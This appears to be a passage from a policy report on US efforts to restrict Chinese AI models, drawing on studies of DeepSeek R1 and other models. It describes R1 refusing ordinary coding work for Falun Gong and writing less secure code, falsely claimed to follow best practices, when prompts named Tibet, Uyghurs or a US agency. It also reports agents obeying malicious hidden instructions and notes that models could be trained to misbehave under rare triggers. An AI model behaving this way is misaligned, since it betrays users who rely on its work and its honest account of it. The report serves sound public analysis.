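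OICTS did this for internet-connected cars. It asked for information in March 2024, proposed a rule in September and finished it in January 2025. Starting with model year 2027, the rule bars cars with certain Chinese or Russian software, and starting with model year 2030, it bars those with certain hardware. That was fast for a federal rule. At the same pace, a rule on AI models could have been ready by the end of 2026.

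The car rule is an imperfect precedent. A few dozen carmakers and importers can certify what is in their vehicles, but anyone can download a model. The rule also exempts most open-source software. Officials could argue that model weights are different because nobody can read billions of numbers the way a programmer reads source code, but they would have to justify restricting open models in offices while allowing open-source software in cars.

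A ban on downloads could also conflict with the emergency law, which does not let the president restrict imports of "informational materials". Courts relied partly on that exception in 2020 when they blocked Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. A rule for cloud companies that host Chinese models would be easier to enforce, and perhaps to defend, than one for everyone who might download them.

### The CrowdStrike study

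Moolenaar based his request on CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). CrowdStrike ran the full R1 model on its own computers, so DeepSeek's app and servers could not affect the results.

The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. They left each task unchanged and varied only the system prompt, the standing instruction that tells a model what role it has. The basic version described a helpful assistant that generates code. Other versions added a customer, a place or both, for example "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". With 121 versions, 50 tasks and five attempts at each, every model in the study received

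121 × 50 × 5 = 30,250 prompts.

A second language model scored each answer from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). To check the model, a person also scored 85 randomly chosen answers, and the model correctly identified vulnerable code in 91% of them. If its mistakes were equally common across prompts, they would make differences between prompts look smaller.

When the prompt had no added words, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time, which CrowdStrike considered good for a model of its time. When the prompt mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike also found that R1's code was significantly less secure when the prompt mentioned Uyghurs or the Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China.

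In one example, R1 wrote a secure payment program when the prompt named no customer. When the prompt named a financial institution in Tibet, R1 put secret values directly in the code and handled users' data unsafely, while claiming to follow PayPal's best practices. In another example, R1 was asked for a website for a Uyghur community and built one with a working administrator's page that anybody could open without logging in. A football fan club's website also had flaws, but much milder ones.

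R1 refused outright to write code for the Falun Gong in 45% of cases. Its visible reasoning often contained a detailed plan for the program, followed by a one-line refusal. Since CrowdStrike was running the bare model, DeepSeek must have trained this behaviour into the weights, deliberately or not.

### What "up to 50%" means

CrowdStrike summarized its result as an increase of "up to 50%" in the likelihood of severe vulnerabilities, and Moolenaar quoted that figure. A reader could take it to mean that half the code was insecure, or that the rate rose by 50 percentage points. The published rates give

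27.2% − 19% = 8.2 percentage points, and 8.2 ÷ 19 ≈ 43%.

So the Tibet prompt produced about eight more insecure programs in every hundred, a relative increase of 43%.

Each version of the prompt got only 250 of the 30,250 answers (50 tasks, five times each), so 27.2% is 68 insecure programs. If the baseline also rests on 250 answers, about 48 of them were insecure. A gap that large would appear by chance roughly 3% of the time, assuming the answers are independent. Among 120 altered prompts, one would expect three or four such gaps even if none of the added words mattered.

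The Tibet figure is therefore weak evidence on its own, but the pattern is more convincing because the subjects Beijing is most sensitive about would be unlikely to stand out by chance.

CrowdStrike could not determine the cause but thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggested that training the model to follow the Party's line had also taught it to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad, which made its work worse in general. Researchers call such side effects emergent misalignment.

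In the letter, published by the Select Committee on the CCP, Moolenaar acknowledged that the cause was unknown but wrote that code for these groups was "consistently more vulnerable". CrowdStrike had cautioned that the effect appears on average, not every time. Moolenaar also warned that Chinese hackers could exploit the flaws. They could exploit any flaw, including those R1 left in 19% of programs when the instructions contained no political words. An American shop or hospital would rarely mention Tibet in its instructions.

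CrowdStrike sells security products, so it benefits when companies worry about AI-written code. But anyone can download R1 and try the same method on their own tasks.

### Later tests

In May 2026 Booz Allen, a large government contractor that also sells AI testing, ran the closest thing to a replication. It tested four Chinese models and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with almost the same prompt. According to its report, *What's in America's Code?* (2026), three of the Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code when the customer was a US government agency.

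| Model | Change in vulnerability score for a US government customer |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder (Alibaba) | +130% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | +20% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | −18% |

This supports Moolenaar's concern about Alibaba much more than the one about DeepSeek. It also differs from CrowdStrike's result, because the trigger here was the American government and not a group that Beijing opposes. A US agency is far more likely than such a group to be a customer for American software.

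Booz Allen's sample was small, however. It ran 3,389 tests, but refusals left only 1,016 to score for vulnerabilities. That averages fewer than eight scored answers for each combination of the five models and 27 trigger conditions, compared with CrowdStrike's 250. Booz Allen repeated its key tests up to 15 times, but a 5% change could still easily be noise. It found no backdoors and said it had no proof that anyone had introduced the flaws on purpose.

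Fox News asked two outside experts about the study, and they disagreed. Lukasz Olejnik, of King's College London, said the evidence did not support the study's claims about cause or about Chinese models as a class, and considered the prompts unnatural. Lennart Heim, formerly of RAND, found the study credible but doubted that the difference was large in practice. He also said that a coding agent may learn whom it works for without being told, for example from a licence notice at the top of a file.

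In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests AI models, found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely as American ones to obey malicious instructions hidden in the material they were processing. This could affect any company that lets such an agent read email or web pages. In July 2026, CAISI and its British counterpart tested the hacking ability of Moonshot's Kimi K3 and found it well below that of other leading models. They did not test whether politics affected the code it wrote.

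### The arguments over a restriction

Supporters can argue for a restriction without proving sabotage. The two House committees that investigated Chinese models in 2026 compared them to equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Small American phone companies kept buying that equipment after a 2012 warning because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The committees argued that models will be harder to remove because a company can modify and rename one and build it into other products.

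They also feared that Beijing would let American companies become dependent on free models and then raise prices or cut off access. Open weights limit that risk because a company can keep using the version it has downloaded. It would lose only later versions, though that could still hurt because models become outdated within months.

Senator Tom Cotton made the case to Lutnick in July 2026. Cotton (2026) was especially worried that defence contractors use the coding tool Cursor, whose agent is based on Kimi, and cited Booz Allen's finding that Chinese models write less secure code for Americans. But Kimi was the one Chinese model whose code did not get worse in that test. Cotton argued more convincingly that audits offer only limited assurance. Testers can't try every prompt, and a developer could in principle train a model to misbehave only in rare circumstances.

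Opponents answer that open weights at least make testing possible. CrowdStrike could run R1 privately, read its reasoning and rule out interference from DeepSeek's servers, which outsiders can't do with a closed model. Running a model locally also keeps data out of China, though it doesn't stop the model from writing bad code.

Enforcement is another difficulty. Tom's Hardware noted that companies could host banned models through subsidiaries, although cloud providers' identity checks would make this harder. A developer could also train an American model on a Chinese model's answers, and a rule based only on where a model was first made would not cover the result. CrowdStrike found that a version of Meta's Llama trained on R1's output often had even stronger biases than R1.

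A ban would affect many American businesses. The three most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese in October 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Airbnb and Thomson Reuters use Qwen. Cotton wrote that nearly 80% of American startups build on Chinese models, but that figure may come from a 2025 guess by the investor Martin Casado, who put the chance at 80%.

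American AI companies on both sides of the dispute over restricting Chinese models have money at stake. OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell access to closed models, pressed for restrictions, according to The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, which summarizes reporting by The New York Times. Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang led the opposition. Nvidia sells chips to companies that run models themselves, and free Chinese models give those companies a reason to buy chips.

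### What the government did

The Commerce Department had already tried something close to what Moolenaar wanted. In summer 2025 it circulated draft rules inside the administration that would have used its supply-chain powers against Chinese open models, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). Officials who feared that regulation would hold back innovation blocked the rules, along with an order that would have made American companies liable for security breaches if they hosted Chinese models.

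On January 23, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that the leaders of OICTS had been removed. Five days later, Moolenaar asked the office to act immediately, in a letter that does not mention the removal. Representative Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat, wrote to Lutnick to ask why he had removed them and whether any rules had stalled as a result (Office of Rep. Debbie Dingell, 2026).

The idea of a ban returned in July, when Moonshot released Kimi K3. Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House Chief of Staff Susie Wiles discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies dealing with the Chinese developers. After protests from Silicon Valley, the administration turned to making American open models more competitive. By late November OICTS had not proposed the rule, and the government had restricted Chinese models mainly in its own offices and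 purchases.

| Measure | Whom it affects | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| State bans on DeepSeek, including in Texas, New York and Virginia | State employees' government devices | In force since early 2025 |
| Pentagon bar on DeepSeek | The department and its contractors | In force |
| Homeland Security order on DeepSeek | Civilian federal agencies | Dated July 24, 2026; made public on October 20 |
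| Pentagon contracting ban on listed companies, including Alibaba and Tencent | The Pentagon | In force since June 30, 2026 |
| Section 1651 of the Senate defence bill | Pentagon use of models from ten Chinese developers, and of models derived from them | Not law |
| China FIREWALL Act | Federal agencies and companies that sell them software built on Chinese models | Introduced October 1, 2026 |
| Public disclosure of Chinese models | American companies | Under discussion |

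The contracting ban described in Tech Times' *Pentagon Bans Alibaba, Baidu, BYD From Defense Contracts June 30* (2026) may do little about open models, because downloading Qwen doesn't require a contract with Alibaba. The two bills would close that gap. In *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, Zhou (2026) expects such limits to discourage private use too, since a software company that sells to both government and business may not want to maintain two versions of its product.

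The disclosure plan, which the Treasury and the White House science office have discussed, would require companies that use Chinese models to say so on their websites. It would be much milder than the rule Moolenaar asked for in January, but he welcomed it in November as "an important step". He added that risks remain even when American companies run the models on their own infrastructure. Reuters reported in September that a federal government website was itself using a Chinese model, from Alibaba, to help the public search proposed regulations.
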